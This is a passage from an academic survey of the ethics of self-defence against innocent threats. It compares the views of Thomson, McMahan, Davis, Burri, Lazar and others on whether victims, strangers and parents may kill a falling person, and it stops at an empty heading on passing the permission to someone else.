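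In McMahan's next case, the falling person has already landed, unconscious but unhurt, and has fatally damaged one of the victim's organs. A surgeon could save the victim by taking the same organ from the falling person, which would kill her. McMahan thinks the surgeon may not do this, and infers that it would also have been wrong to kill her moments earlier, as she fell. He accepts that most people would probably distinguish the two killings, but questions whether they can defend the distinction, because he thinks a surgeon may take an organ from a murderer who has just run somebody over, even though the murderer no longer threatens anyone. People who would forbid that operation too can consistently resist his inference, since they think using someone's body is especially bad.

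McMahan also offers a pair of cases that does not depend on timing. In the first, a villain puts a gun to your head and orders you to kill an unconscious stranger. Most people think you may not. In the second, he puts you at the bottom of a well with a ray gun and drops the same stranger on you. Most people think you may fire. In both cases, the villain has arranged things so that you will die unless you kill an innocent person who has done nothing, and you would be safe if she were not there. The only difference McMahan can find is that the villain's weapon is a gun in one case and the stranger's body in the other. This is his best argument because it tests whether the falling body matters in itself. Defenders of the victim's permission have to say either that it does, as Tadros once did, or that the victim may obey the gunman.

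### Why responsibility might matter

McMahan originally based liability on culpability, and two of his examples from 1994 show why he does not base it on who poses the threat. In the first, a police officer shoots at a murderer to prevent another murder. The officer poses a lethal threat, but the murderer may not shoot back. In the second, a mine shaft has collapsed on two miners, and rescuers will arrive in five hours. The air would last one man that long, but it will run out within three hours if both keep breathing. One of the miners caused the collapse to kill the other, and he has an oxygen tank that will keep him alive for two more hours. He is no longer doing anything dangerous, yet McMahan thinks the innocent miner may take the tank by force.

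McMahan now thinks that responsibility is enough for liability, even without culpability. If someone knowingly takes a risk and it turns out badly, it is fairer for that person to bear the harm than for the person they endanger. One objection is that people do not always choose to take the risk. If the murderous twin in the earlier example is a notorious killer of children, the resident who mistakes his innocent brother for him has evidence that she must use force to protect her child. It seems harsh to hold her liable for doing what she had every reason to think was her duty. But this objection would only reduce the number of people who are liable, so it would not make the falling person liable.

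The account treats the victim and the stranger alike. Both may kill the careful driver whose car has gone out of control, but neither may kill the falling person. They could presumably inflict a minor injury on her, since McMahan thinks even an uninvolved passer-by would have to accept some harm to save a life. If the victim tried to kill her anyway, he would be responsible for an unjust threat to her, which implies that she could kill him in self-defence. Many people find it hard to believe that the victim must wait to die. How much this counts against the account depends on whether McMahan has explained that conviction away.

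Hereth (2019), in *The Resurrection of Radical Pacifism*, goes further and denies that liability ever justifies harming anyone, even a murderer. One of Hereth's arguments is that if each culpable attacker is liable, there seems to be no limit to how many of them a single victim may kill. Another is that nobody should ever kill casually, yet the usual view would let a defender kill an attacker without much thought when there are far more reasons than necessary for doing so.

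The obvious objection is that someone attacked by a murderer may surely fight for her life. Hereth replies that permitting unlimited killing is also radical. But a theory could limit how many attackers a victim may kill and still allow her to kill some. Hereth's view rules out Thomson's justification for killing the falling person, but denying that people can be liable does not by itself rule out a prerogative or a lesser-evil justification.

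### Starting from the victim

Lang (2017) argues in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?* that philosophers have paid too much attention to whether the attacker is liable and too little to the fact that the victim is not. He returns to the example of the rolling stone, which a man in its path may destroy with a bazooka even though stones cannot do wrong. Defenders therefore do not always have to be responding to a wrongful threat.

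McMahan holds that the falling person's movements are neither permissible nor impermissible. He infers that the victim may not fire, because the falling person is doing nothing impermissible. Lang asks why this should settle the matter when she is not doing anything permissible either. He argues that rights exist to protect people's interests, so people who have not endangered anybody should normally have some permissible way to protect themselves. He concludes that the victim may act against anything that threatens him without permission, whether or not it wrongs him. Lang calls all such threats "broadly liable", including the stone.

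The falling person, unlike a stone, has a life of her own to lose. Lang answers that the victim does too, so they are tied in moral status. McMahan would break the tie by saying that it is better to let someone die than to kill. Lang objects that if the victim doesn't defend himself, the falling person will kill him, so there will be a killing either way. This is true, but the victim's own choice is between killing her and letting himself die, and people who think that killing is worse than letting die usually mean it to apply to choices like his.

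Lang also has to explain why the victim may not kill a bystander. He says a bystander is not broadly liable because she does not threaten the victim. That gives the right verdict, but it assumes that threatening someone makes a moral difference even when one is not responsible for the threat, and Otsuka argues that it does not.

Lang allows third parties to defend a victim against a culpable attacker, but he does not say whether a stranger may shoot the falling person or whether she may shoot back. His premises could support either answer about the stranger. If the victim's nonliability makes the falling person a legitimate target, anyone might be permitted to shoot her, but the permission might be the victim's alone if his nonliability only guarantees him the means to protect his own interests.

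### The verdicts compared

On most of these accounts, third parties have nothing to inherit, because either they already have the same justification as the victim or the victim has no permission to pass on. The question of inheritance therefore arises only if the victim's permission is agent-relative, as Quong thinks. Wellman likewise treats the dispute about third parties as one between agent-neutral and agent-relative theorists.

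| Account | May the victim kill the falling person? | May a stranger kill her? | May she fight back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights violation (Thomson) | Yes | Yes, but he need not | No |
| Duty to bear costs (Frowe) | Yes | Yes, and he apparently must if it costs him nothing | No |
| Weaker claims (Walen) | Yes, if her claim is weak enough | Yes, on the same condition | Depends on how the two claims compare |
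| Victim's nonliability (Lang) | Yes | No stated verdict | No stated verdict |
| Responsibility (Otsuka, McMahan) | Normally no | Normally no | Yes, by implication |
| Pacifism (Hereth) | Not on grounds of liability | Not on grounds of liability | Not on grounds of liability |
| Prerogative (Quong) | Yes | Not without a further justification | Yes |

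## What may an unrelated bystander do?

In 1991 Thomson argued that a stranger may defend the victim whenever the victim may defend himself, but an earlier example of hers seems to suggest otherwise. In *A Defense of Abortion*, Thomson (1971) imagines that you are trapped in a tiny house with a rapidly growing child. You are already up against the wall, and the child will soon crush you. The child may get hurt but will eventually burst the house open and walk away. Thomson could understand onlookers saying that they could not choose between your life and the child's. But she insisted that "it cannot be concluded that you too can do nothing", since you may attack the child to save your life.

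The house stands for the body of a pregnant woman who will die unless she has an abortion. Thomson accepted that onlookers could refuse to act, but she doubted that refusing was always impartial. If two men will freeze to death without a coat and one of them owns it, somebody who says "I cannot choose between you" is ignoring the owner's claim. The woman likewise owns the house, and an onlooker could side with her for that reason, although the example on its own suggests that a victim may do something that onlookers may not.

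Ownership doesn't settle the well case so easily. Kamm thinks the victim's ownership of his body gives him a claim against the person falling towards him, even if the wind blew her into the well. But she also owns her body, which the ray gun would vaporise, so an onlooker who sides with the victim has to explain why his claim is stronger.

### A permission that strangers do not share

Davis (1984), in *Abortion and Self-Defense*, suggested why victims and onlookers might differ. She was writing about abortions that save the woman's life, which a doctor normally performs. She thought that writers who otherwise disagreed were too confident that the doctor's involvement made no difference. Baruch Brody, a firm opponent of abortion, called it irrelevant. Donald Regan, who was far more permissive, thought that if the woman could defend herself against the fetus, surely "a doctor may help".

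In her main example, Alice and Ben are climbing a mountain when a rockslide threatens to sweep Ben off his ledge. Alice is on a narrow ledge directly below. If Ben lands there, he will probably escape serious injury but will kill her. She can save herself by tugging his rope, which will send him past her ledge to his death.

If Ben were attacking Alice out of hostility, anybody would have a reason to prefer her survival. Davis thinks the same could be true if Ben were psychotic, since he would be more likely than Alice to harm others later. But Ben is merely falling. People who fall are not generally more dangerous or less deserving than people who stand still, and who falls on whom is a matter of luck. Davis concludes that there is no impartial reason to prefer Alice's survival.

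Davis nevertheless thinks that Alice may tug the rope, because Alice's life has a special value to her, even if it is worth no more than Ben's. Ben's life has the same special value to him, so he may try to land on her ledge. Davis does not think this lets either of them do whatever survival requires. For example, if Ben landed and Alice survived, Davis doubts that he may take her warm clothing or her share of the food to keep himself alive.

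Suppose a third climber, who is in no danger, can reach the rope. According to Davis, Alice's permission cannot oblige this climber to help her, because Ben's permission would then oblige the climber to help Ben, and the climber cannot do both. Davis adds that permissions are weaker than rights, and that even a right to life does not entitle people to whatever they need to stay alive.

Davis argues that Alice's permission does not even allow a bystander to help her. He could go on living if Alice died, even if he would not wish to, so he does not have her reason for acting. Besides, if Alice's permission were enough to let him help her, Ben's would be enough to let him help Ben. Perhaps he could then help whichever of them he liked. Davis is not sure of this, because anyone who chooses between people with equal claims has to defend the choice, and she suggests that he might have to toss a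 coin.

This argument shows only that a stranger cannot rely on Alice's reason. He might still have a reason of his own, as Davis accepts. She has no doubt that a doctor may perform an abortion to save a woman's life, but she thinks the justification must come from something other than self-defence. She points to the unusual way a fetus depends on the woman's body. Nothing similar is obviously true of Ben, so the third climber's intervention is harder to justify than the doctor's.

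### Thomson's reply

In her 1991 article, Thomson rejects Davis's proposal. She argues that if the facts about the falling person did not permit a stranger to intervene for you, they could hardly permit you to intervene for yourself. She also argues that the faultlessness of both people does not stop the victim from choosing between them, so it should not stop a stranger. This is her reply to those who ask what entitles a stranger to choose between two faultless people. She concludes that the permission cannot rest on the victim's partiality, since a stranger has no special attachment to the victim's life.

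The argument depends on a link between what victims may do and what strangers may do, which Davis denies. One of Thomson's defenses of the link is that we have no general permission to kill other people to save ourselves, since the starving prisoner may not eat the baby. Davis could limit the permission to killing people who will otherwise kill us, but Thomson objects that this limit has no rationale if what matters is that I am the one at risk. Quong later tried to supply a rationale with the means principle, which explains why the prisoner may not eat the baby but has trouble with some of Steinhoff's cases.

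Thomson also asks why there is no matching permission for third parties. If it is a basic fact that I may kill a person who will otherwise kill me, it might equally be a basic fact that a stranger may do so for me. Davis has a better answer because she derives the victim's permission from the value his life has to him, rather than treating it as a basic fact. The stranger lacks this justification because his own life is not at stake.

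Thomson's most important objection starts from her view that if I am permitted to do something to save myself, I must also be permitted to do it to save a person I love. A defender of partiality can agree and extend the permission to loved ones. Thomson replies that a boring man would then be "undefendable" in circumstances where others could have defended him if he had been charming enough to be loved.

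This is uncomfortable, but "undefendable" overstates it, because the bore may still defend himself. Friendless people are also at a disadvantage in ordinary rescues, since a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people may presumably choose a friend. The bore's case is more troubling because it involves killing, and it seems wrong that a person's charm should determine whether others may kill to save him. Someone could reply that the falling person's safety shouldn't depend on whether the victim has friends nearby either, and that this is a reason to restrict the permission to the victim.

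Finally, Thomson suspects that Davis and others have mistaken an excuse for a permission. A terrified victim who wrongly kills to survive may have an excuse, and so may a parent who kills for a child, but a calm stranger who did the same would have none. This would explain why people feel victims have more latitude than strangers. The explanation will not persuade anyone who thinks the victim in the well does nothing wrong.

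Because the argument links the two permissions, it also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that the stranger may not fire could conclude, as McMahan does, that the victim may not fire either. Thomson counts it in favour of her account if people who think the falling person keeps her right against the victim also think she keeps it against a stranger. It counts against her account if people think the victim may fire but the stranger may not.

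### Reactions to falling people and innocent attackers

How many people hold that combination of views is an empirical question, but the philosophers answer it informally. Thomson suspects that some people would merely excuse a victim who killed the drugged driver, and that even more would merely excuse one who killed a falling person. Davis reports a conversation in which Thomson was disinclined to judge the two climbers the same way as a pedestrian and a man blown off a roof by a gust of wind. One possible reason is that climbers accept the risks of climbing. McMahan also relies on an impression when he claims that common sense clearly supports killing an innocent attacker for somebody else only when the defender and the victim are close.

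An experiment could test these impressions by varying who holds the weapon and who poses the threat. Participants would have to judge separately whether the killing was permissible and whether it was excusable, since Thomson's explanation depends on people confusing the two. Thomson would gain support if most people who allowed the victim to shoot a falling person also allowed a stranger to, and Davis would gain support if they often allowed only the victim to. Either result would show which of them had more contrary judgments to explain, though not who was right.

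Davis's treatment of psychotic attackers implies that a stranger may sometimes stop an innocent attacker even though he may not stop a falling person. She bases the difference on the attacker's future danger, which fits some cases badly. The driver whom a villain has drugged will be harmless once the drug wears off, so he is no more likely than the victim to hurt anyone else. If a dangerous murderer is blown off a roof while doing nothing wrong, Davis's reasoning would give a stranger grounds to kill him to save the pedestrian below, although his being a murderer has nothing to do with his fall. McMahan argues that even a culpable person counts as an innocent bystander with respect to a threat unrelated to his culpability.

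Another possible difference is that an innocent attacker acts. A man who lunges with a knife because he believes that demons are chasing him is carrying out a plan, whereas Ben is merely falling. This might matter if only actions can violate rights. But McMahan's hypnotised jumper, who throws himself off a roof under an irresistible compulsion, is hard to classify as either acting or merely falling. The less control an attacker has, the more he resembles a falling person, and it would be odd if a stranger's permission to kill disappeared at some precise level of control.

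Benbaji (2005), in *Culpable Bystanders, Innocent Threats and the Ethics of Self-Defense*, denies that a justification for killing in self-defence can be essentially agent-relative. He grants that some justifications are personal. For example, only the official executioner may carry out a death sentence, and only you may punish your son. But even these can be shared to some extent, because other people may help you punish him. Benbaji also thinks that a victim who kills an innocent attacker is not merely excused, but he denies that this makes the victim justified. If an act can fall between excused and justified, Thomson cannot infer that the victim is justified just because "excused" sounds too harsh.

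One of Benbaji's examples suggests that an attacker's innocence can matter more to an observer than to the victim. A psychotic man attacks a very good runner, who could easily escape but prefers to stay and fight. The runner starts to lose, and his life is in danger. Benbaji is not at all sure that an observer may save the runner by killing the attacker. If the attacker were a villain, an observer would have much less reason to hesitate.

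### Tossing a coin

Exactly one person will die whether the stranger at the top of the well stays out, fires, or tosses a coin and acts on the result, so the number of deaths gives no reason to prefer any of these policies. Tossing a coin seems fairest because it gives each person an even chance of surviving, but the stranger then has an even chance of killing somebody.

Burri (2015), in *The Toss-Up Between a Profiting, Innocent Threat and His Victim*, argues that even the victim should toss a coin. She gives the full argument in a chapter of her doctoral thesis, *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm* (2014). In her version of the well case, the wind has blown Bob towards you, and he will survive only if he lands on you. You are both innocent, and only one of you can survive. Burri therefore sees you as two people with competing claims to the same good, continued life.

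She then asks whether either claim is stronger. You would be acting if you shot Bob, whereas he is only falling, and she agrees with McMahan that Bob cannot have a duty to avoid what he cannot avoid. But if he could steer away from you, he would have to do so even if he would lose a foot. Burri thinks this matters even though he cannot steer. You must respect Bob's rights partly because he is the kind of being who would have to respect yours. It would be unjust to require you to respect his rights while forbidding you to impose on him the harm he would have to accept if he could steer.

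She compares this to telling a boy to share his Halloween sweets with his sister, partly because his sister would have to share hers. If the sister can't reach her sweets but he can, it would be unfair to forbid him to take his share. The comparison helps to show that a duty can matter even when the person who would have it cannot act on it, but it is less clear that this extends to cases involving a risk of death.

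Burri next asks how much harm Bob would have to accept to avoid crushing you. She argues that he would not have to die, even though you must let a falling piano crush you if you could stop it only by also killing Paul, a stranger standing at a window. You can avoid harming Paul by doing nothing, whereas Bob would have to inflict harm on himself. A duty to put your life above his own would be incompatible with a proper sense of his own worth, so he would only have to treat your interests as equal to his. She considers giving him a slight advantage because he would only be allowing his body to harm you, but she thinks the benefit he gets from your being there cancels it.

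That leaves you and Bob with equal claims to something indivisible. It would be fairest for you to vaporise yourself and let Bob hit the ground, so that neither of you got anything, but this would waste a life. Burri follows the philosopher John Broome in thinking that a lottery is the best compromise, because an equal chance partly satisfies each claim. If you shoot without tossing a coin, you deprive Bob of a chance that was rightfully his.

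Burri tests the argument by changing the well example. If padding covers the bottom, Bob no longer benefits from your presence, because he would survive without you. She thinks you may then take at most an even chance, and should give him slightly better odds if you can. If a spear is about to kill you and Bob is falling harmlessly behind it, he is no different from a bystander, so you may not fire at both of them or toss a coin to decide whether to fire.

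The case for the coin toss therefore depends on the argument that Bob's claim is weaker than a bystander's, since nobody may toss a coin to decide whether to kill Paul. McMahan denies that people must bear a greater burden to stop their own bodies from killing someone, and if he is right, you may not impose an even chance of death on Bob. Burri also treats Bob's advantage and disadvantage as cancelling out exactly without measuring either, which is suspiciously neat.

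On Burri's view, nearly the same rules still apply to victims and strangers. She thinks an uninvolved bystander should generally intervene to ensure that the right people bear the right amount of harm. But he may have a prerogative to stay out, because morality may not require him to risk having to kill one innocent person to give another a fair chance. Davis also suggests a coin toss for the stranger, but she would let Alice tug the rope without one.

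Tadros takes a similar view of conflicts in general. According to *Why We Shouldn't Reject Conflicts*, he thinks two shipwrecked people should toss a coin for a piece of wreckage that can carry only one of them, rather than fight over it. The article argues that this view rests on unwarranted assumptions and is inconsistent with his own reasoning about using people as means. Whoever is right, a coin toss is easier to defend in the shipwreck than in the well, because neither swimmer has to kill the other to act on the result.

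### Helping the falling person

A stranger could also protect the falling person, for example by shooting the victim before he fires. On Thomson's account, this would be wrong because the falling person is not permitted to fight back, and nobody else may fight back for her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, when an aggressor is liable, third parties may typically intervene only for the victim.

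McMahan's account seems to have the opposite implication. If a victim who fires makes himself liable to defensive force, that liability is an impartial fact, so a stranger could act on it just as the falling person could. The stranger would then be permitted to kill a trapped and blameless man for trying to stay alive, if nothing less would stop him. McMahan could say that panic reduces the victim's responsibility, but that would not apply to a victim who aimed calmly. This implication is at least as hard to accept as the claim that the victim must wait to die.

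If the victim and the falling person instead have matching prerogatives, neither is liable, and a stranger who gives neither life extra weight has no justification for killing either of them. It is harder to say whether he may make the ray gun jam. This would not wound the victim, and on Quong's view the victim has no claim that the falling person submit, but it would ensure that the victim died. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar dispute, in which an engineer is about to turn a trolley away from five people and onto a workman, who could save himself by jamming the switch. McMahan thinks the workman may jam it, and Frowe thinks he may not. But the workman is trying to save his own life. A stranger who jammed the ray gun would need some other reason for preferring the falling person, and if Davis is right, no such reason exists.

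### Saving the victim without killing

Suppose the stranger has a rope instead of a ray gun and can pull the victim clear. Without the victim to land on, the falling person will die. The stranger may surely pull the rope, even if he may not fire the ray gun. McMahan says that people who duck are refusing to save somebody, because staying put would shield the other possible victim. Likewise, by pulling the rope, the stranger helps the victim refuse to save the falling person by cushioning the fall.

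Burri draws the line in the same place. If a hungry bear is chasing two hikers, the faster one may run without offering the other a coin toss, but may not stab the slower one to delay him. In her view, people may favour themselves only when they can do so without inflicting a harm that the other person has no duty to bear. Stepping aside in a wide well meets this condition. The stranger's own life is not at stake, so he has no prerogative to favour himself, but he doesn't need one to pull the rope, because the falling person has no claim to land on the victim.

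A coin toss is best suited to cases in which the stranger can rescue either person without killing the other. Suppose a rockslide has left Alice and Ben hanging from separate ledges, and the stranger has time to reach only one. If he tosses a coin, the loser dies because no one came to help. In the ray gun case, a falling person who loses the toss dies because the stranger shoots her. Even Thomson accepts that agent-relative permissions have a role in cases that involve only the distribution of benefits, so the stranger could perhaps choose to save a friend without tossing a coin.

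Redirecting a threat falls between rescuing and shooting. In one of Thomson's examples, a villain pushes a heavy man off a cliff towards you as you lie on your deck. You can shift your awning, which will deflect him onto the road below and kill him. Thomson treats this like blowing up the drugged driver's truck, but McMahan thinks there is usually a weaker presumption against redirecting a threat than against creating a new one. In 1994 he allowed that partiality might permit potential victims to redirect a threat away from themselves if the harm was proportionate, though he noted that the role of partiality was controversial. A neighbour who shifted the awning for you could appeal to the weaker presumption, but not to your partiality towards yourself.

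### Two victims and one threat

If there were a second victim at the bottom of the well, the falling person would crush two people unless the stranger fired, so firing would kill one person to save two. But saving two people is usually not enough to justify killing one bystander as the lesser evil. The second victim therefore does most to justify firing if a falling person has a weaker claim against being killed than a bystander does.

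Thomson discusses a similar change in trolley cases. A stranger may not turn a trolley away from one person and onto another, but he may turn it away from five and onto one. She points out that saying five is four more than one explains little. In an earlier book she had proposed that deciding in advance to turn the trolley, before any of the six people knew who would be where, would improve the chances of them all.

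Her idea can be applied to the well by considering each person's chances before anyone knows who will fall. With one victim, each person has an even chance of survival whether or not the stranger would fire. With two victims, each of the three people has two chances in three if he would fire and one in three if he wouldn't, so all three would have had reason to agree to his firing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same odds would give people reason to agree to killing a baby to feed two starving people. Thomson herself says that saving more lives overall does not justify just anything.

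Benbaji thinks that if one person innocently threatens ten, it is desirable for a third party to intervene, since an impartial observer would prefer to save the ten. He then supposes that ten people innocently threaten one, who can kill all ten in self-defence, and that a stranger can save the ten only by killing the one. Benbaji finds killing the one much more problematic in this case, although the stranger would again be killing one person to save ten. If he is right, victims and innocent threats are not quite equal even from an impartial point of view, and Davis's claim that there is no impartial reason to prefer Alice to Ben needs some qualification.

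When there are two victims, the stranger's permission can also depend on what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Parry's view that if a victim validly refuses help, a defender must not count the benefit to that victim. Suppose that saving two people would justify killing the falling person but saving one would not. If one victim told the stranger not to shoot, the stranger could no longer justify shooting to save the other. But if the other victim has a prerogative and a ray gun, he could still shoot to save himself.

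## May parents, partners and friends kill an innocent threat?

Suppose the victim at the bottom of the well is a boy, and his mother is at the top with the ray gun. The woman falling towards him is a stranger to them both. On Thomson's view, the mother may fire because anyone may. But if Davis is right that an unrelated bystander has no reason to prefer the victim, the mother needs a justification that the bystander lacks.

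If a mother may kill a stranger who innocently threatens her son's life, the reason may be that his life matters so much to her that she has her own prerogative to save it. She may instead have a duty to protect him that is strong enough to override the stranger's right not to be killed. Or she may be acting on his prerogative, in which case being his mother matters only because it puts her in a position to act for him.

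Philosophers disagree in a similar way about partiality in general. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* describes the projects view, on which you have reason to favour some people because of the projects that are essential to who you are. On the relationships view, the reason comes from the value of the relationship.

### The mother's own prerogative

In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, Lazar (2013) argues for extending prerogatives to loved ones. Suppose a woman may save her own life by diverting a meteor onto an innocent bystander. If she would die to save her daughter, she must regard life without her daughter as worse than death. She does not have to die to spare the bystander, so she should not have to bear a loss that is at least as bad. She may therefore divert the meteor to save her daughter too.

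This argument will persuade only people who already think the mother may kill to save herself. It also makes her permission depend on her willingness to die, so a father who loved his daughter but would not die for her could not use it. Strong attachment also cannot be enough, because a collector who would rather die than lose a painting may not kill an innocent person to keep it. The obvious explanation is that a painting is not worth a life, however much its owner loves it. If so, the mother's permission must depend partly on the value of what she would lose, not only on how she feels about it.

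### A duty to the child

Lazar's main argument relies on associative duties, which people owe to one another because they share a morally important relationship. His examples are good relationships between parents and children, lovers, friends and comrades-in-arms, which involve affection, mutual understanding and shared history. He thinks such relationships strengthen duties in two ways. A father must take greater risks to save his son from drowning than to save a stranger, and his duty to his son also weighs more against his duties to other people. The second claim is controversial because most philosophers deny that duties to loved ones can override a serious duty not to harm others.

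Lazar uses three cases to argue that a woman should divert a meteor from her daughter onto a bystander if that is the only way to save her. In the first, a meteor will kill five people unless the woman diverts it onto one bystander, and he thinks she should divert it. In the second, one meteor is heading for five strangers and another for her daughter. She has only one missile, and he thinks she should save her daughter. In the third, a single meteor is heading for her daughter, and she can save her only by diverting it onto a bystander. Lazar reasons that if her daughter's claim outweighs that of the five, and theirs outweighs the bystander's, then her daughter's claim outweighs the bystander's.

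He illustrates the reasoning with admittedly arbitrary numbers. Each total combines the interests of the person who would die with the wrongness of killing them or letting them die.

| What the woman would do | Interests at stake | Wrongness of the act | Total reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one bystander | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Let five strangers die | 5 × 100 | 5 × 110 | 1,050 |
| Let her daughter die | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |

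Most of the daughter's total comes from the wrongness of abandoning her. If the relationship only doubled the weight of her interests, the total would be 310, and the woman would not be permitted to divert the meteor. The argument therefore works only if abandoning a daughter is about as wrong as killing a stranger.

Someone could accept Lazar's verdict about the two meteors without accepting this. Perhaps the woman may save her daughter only because losing a child is too much to ask of anyone. If so, we can infer little from the verdict about what she may do to a bystander. Lazar takes this objection seriously. He thinks you may save yourself from a meteor instead of saving ten strangers, and that you may divert meteors from those ten even if this kills two others. Yet you surely may not kill two people to save yourself.

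He replies that the woman would be fulfilling a duty as well as avoiding a loss. It is generous to let a meteor destroy the only copy of your book in order to save someone else's, but it is not generous to let your son die in order to save someone else's son. This is good evidence that parents have duties that do not reduce to self-interest, but weaker evidence that those duties outweigh a stranger's right not to be killed.

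Lazar and Quong therefore disagree about how the mother's justification works. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quong treats the prerogative as a justification alongside liability and lesser evil. Applied to the mother, his account would permit her to fire even though killing the falling woman is not the lesser evil. For Lazar, her duty changes what counts as the lesser evil when she is the one acting. Letting the boy die could be the greater evil for her, but not for a stranger beside her with the same gun.

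### Where the explanations disagree

If the mother has only a prerogative, she may fire but does not have to. On Lazar's preferred view, she must divert the meteor in the third case, so a mother who could not bring herself to kill a bystander would act wrongly. He is less sure that she must save her daughter instead of five strangers. He thinks she would wrong her daughter by saving the five, but concedes that doing so might be permissible.

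A defender of prerogatives could also conclude that the mother must fire. Parents may have to use every permissible means of protecting their children, and the prerogative might make firing permissible. The mother would then have to use her prerogative, although prerogatives are supposed to leave people a choice.

Suppose the person with the ray gun is a father who left before his son was born and feels nothing for him, so he has no prerogative based on love. Lazar's argument does not cover him either, because it applies only to good relationships, though Lazar allows that relationships may create other duties. Yet many people would think he still owes his son protection. Steinhoff's example of the parent who wants a child dead for an inheritance supports this view. If the father could act on his son's prerogative, the estrangement would not matter.

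An adult son might refuse to be saved. In *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, Parry (2017) imagines a man in a lift while a murderer saws through the cable. The man is deeply committed to non-violence and refuses to let a rescuer shoot the murderer. Many people think the rescuer must respect his refusal.

If the mother's son shouted to her not to shoot, Parry's rule against counting a benefit that the victim has refused would undermine a justification like Lazar's, which counts the son's interests. He would also be refusing to let her act on his prerogative. But her own prerogative depends on what she would lose, which his refusal does not reduce, so it would still seem to let her kill an innocent stranger to save him. Anyone who relies on her prerogative should therefore add that a competent victim can veto his own defence. A five-year-old could not, because he is too young to refuse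 validly.

Affection can also go unreturned. Suppose a man considers a colleague his closest friend, but she barely remembers his name. If attachment is enough to permit killing an innocent threat, he may kill a stranger who is falling towards her, and an obsessive fan may do the same for a singer. Thomson objected that partiality would leave a boring man without defenders. The problem here is that infatuation would make it permissible to kill an innocent person. Lazar avoids this result by requiring a valuable relationship that both people share. If the man were acting on his colleague's prerogative, it would not matter whether he liked her.

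The explanations can also have different implications for what the mother may do to bystanders. McMahan, in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, suggests that some relationships may give people stronger reasons than their relation to themselves does. A mother might then be justified in killing a bystander as a side effect of saving her child, even if the child would not be justified in doing the same to save himself. If so, she could not be acting on the child's prerogative, because it would not permit the killing.

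### Withholding help and killing

Critics of partiality can accept that the mother may save her son before a stranger and still deny that she may kill a stranger to save him. *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants* (Lefkowitz 2009) raises the possibility that favouring compatriots is justifiable when people prevent harm but never when they cause it.

Lazar replies that the difference between killing and failing to save is a matter of degree. Most people would divert a meteor from five strangers onto one, so the right not to be killed can sometimes give way to the need to save others. He sees no reason why a daughter's claim could not override it too. But McMahan points out that a choice involving killing may raise considerations that do not arise when we are only choosing whom to save. The weight of the daughter's claim against the five might then be a poor guide to its weight against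 the bystander.

McMahan mainly objects that Lazar's examples involve redirecting an existing threat. Suppose a parent can stop the meteor only by setting off an explosion that will kill a bystander. McMahan thinks the parent may not set it off. The mother at the well would also create a new threat by firing her ray gun. She also intends to hit the falling woman, whereas the death of the bystander under the meteor is a side effect.

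Lazar's *A Reply to McMahan* answers that intention is only one of several factors that affect how wrong a killing is, and that duties to loved ones can justify some of the less wrongful ways of killing nonliable people. His original article lists reasons why killing a soldier is usually less wrong than killing a civilian. The killer is less likely to be using the soldier as a means, and the soldier is more likely to be liable, has often chosen to face danger and can usually fight back. Only the first of these reasons helps the mother, because the falling woman is not liable, did not choose to face danger and cannot defend herself.

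Lazar's argument therefore better supports a mother who shifts an awning to deflect a falling man away from her son, since she would be redirecting a threat. To justify using the ray gun, he would have to show either that creating a new threat and aiming it at someone makes little difference or that a falling person has a weaker claim than a bystander.

### The falling person's parents

If the falling woman's father is at the top of the well, he has the same reasons to save her as the boy's mother has to save him. If neither the boy nor the woman is liable, it is hard to see why only one parent may use force to save their child. In his Public Ethics Radio interview, Quong treats the careful driver and the pedestrian as morally symmetrical, so on his view the driver's wife has no reason to stand aside for the pedestrian's husband.

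Lazar accepts a similar result in war, where he thinks soldiers on both sides can sometimes be justified in fighting to protect people who are not liable. McMahan rejects this, but mostly because one side is fighting for an unjust cause, which neither parent is doing. People who accept that the victim and the falling person may fight each other should not be surprised that their parents may fight too.

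The harder question is whom the father may kill. He could shoot the mother, who is about to kill his daughter. But if the floor is soft enough that his daughter does not need the boy as a cushion, the father could instead shoot the boy without using him as a means, and the mother would then have no reason to fire. Yet the boy is unarmed and threatens nobody. To rule out killing him, defenders of partiality have to say that killing people who pose threats is easier to justify than killing people who do not. Appealing to a parent's love or duty does not avoid the dispute about whether a falling person is like a bystander.

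### Colleagues, soldiers and compatriots

McMahan thinks partiality could justify killing a bystander, if at all, only in the closest relationships, such as parent and child. Being neighbours has some moral significance, but you may not kill a bystander to save your neighbour. The same presumably goes for colleagues who are not also friends. On Lazar's numbers, even a daughter's claim outweighs a bystander's by only 100, so a much weaker relationship would not be enough.

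Soldiers who have fought together may be as close as relatives. Lazar cites a 1944 survey of 568 American infantrymen who had fought in Sicily and North Africa. Apart from wanting to finish the task, they named group solidarity and thoughts of home and loved ones as their main reasons for carrying on. These findings about soldiers' motives don't establish what soldiers are permitted to do.

McMahan doubts that the bonds between soldiers help to justify killing. If soldiers fight for a just cause, he thinks an enemy who attacks them is usually liable already. If their cause is unjust, their bond grew out of wrongdoing, and the comrade they want to protect may be liable. But this reasoning does not cover the drugged twelve-year-old in McMahan's earlier example, who is not responsible for the threat he poses. A soldier who shot him to save a close comrade would need the same kind of justification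 as the mother at the well.

Lazar also limits when a relationship can justify killing. The German policemen of Reserve Police Battalion 101, who murdered Polish Jews, reported strong loyalty to one another. Lazar argues that a relationship built on knowingly inflicting such wrongs can no longer justify anything. A duty to a loved one also weakens if he or she is to blame for the danger. If the boy had deliberately caused the woman's fall, his mother could not cite her duty to him to justify killing the woman. Nor could she kill a stranger for organs to save her son, however good their relationship, because she would be using the stranger.

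Frances Kamm and Thomas Hurka extend partiality to compatriots. Kamm thinks a pilot fighting a just war should choose a raid that will kill 200 enemy civilians as a side effect over an equally useful raid that will kill 100 of the pilot's fellow citizens. She compares this to diverting a trolley onto strangers instead of onto yourself. Lefkowitz replies that the person on the track would lose her life, whereas a state almost always survives the loss of 100 citizens. He adds that a permission to favour yourself cannot create a duty to favour your compatriots. He also rejects Kamm's and Hurka's comparisons with parents who favour their children.

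Lazar's argument does not require duties to compatriots as such, because most people's families and friends live in their country, and an army that defends the country protects them too. But a soldier is not the parent of most of the children he defends, so he can rely on their parents' duties only if one person's reasons can justify another's actions.

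## Can a victim pass the permission to someone else?

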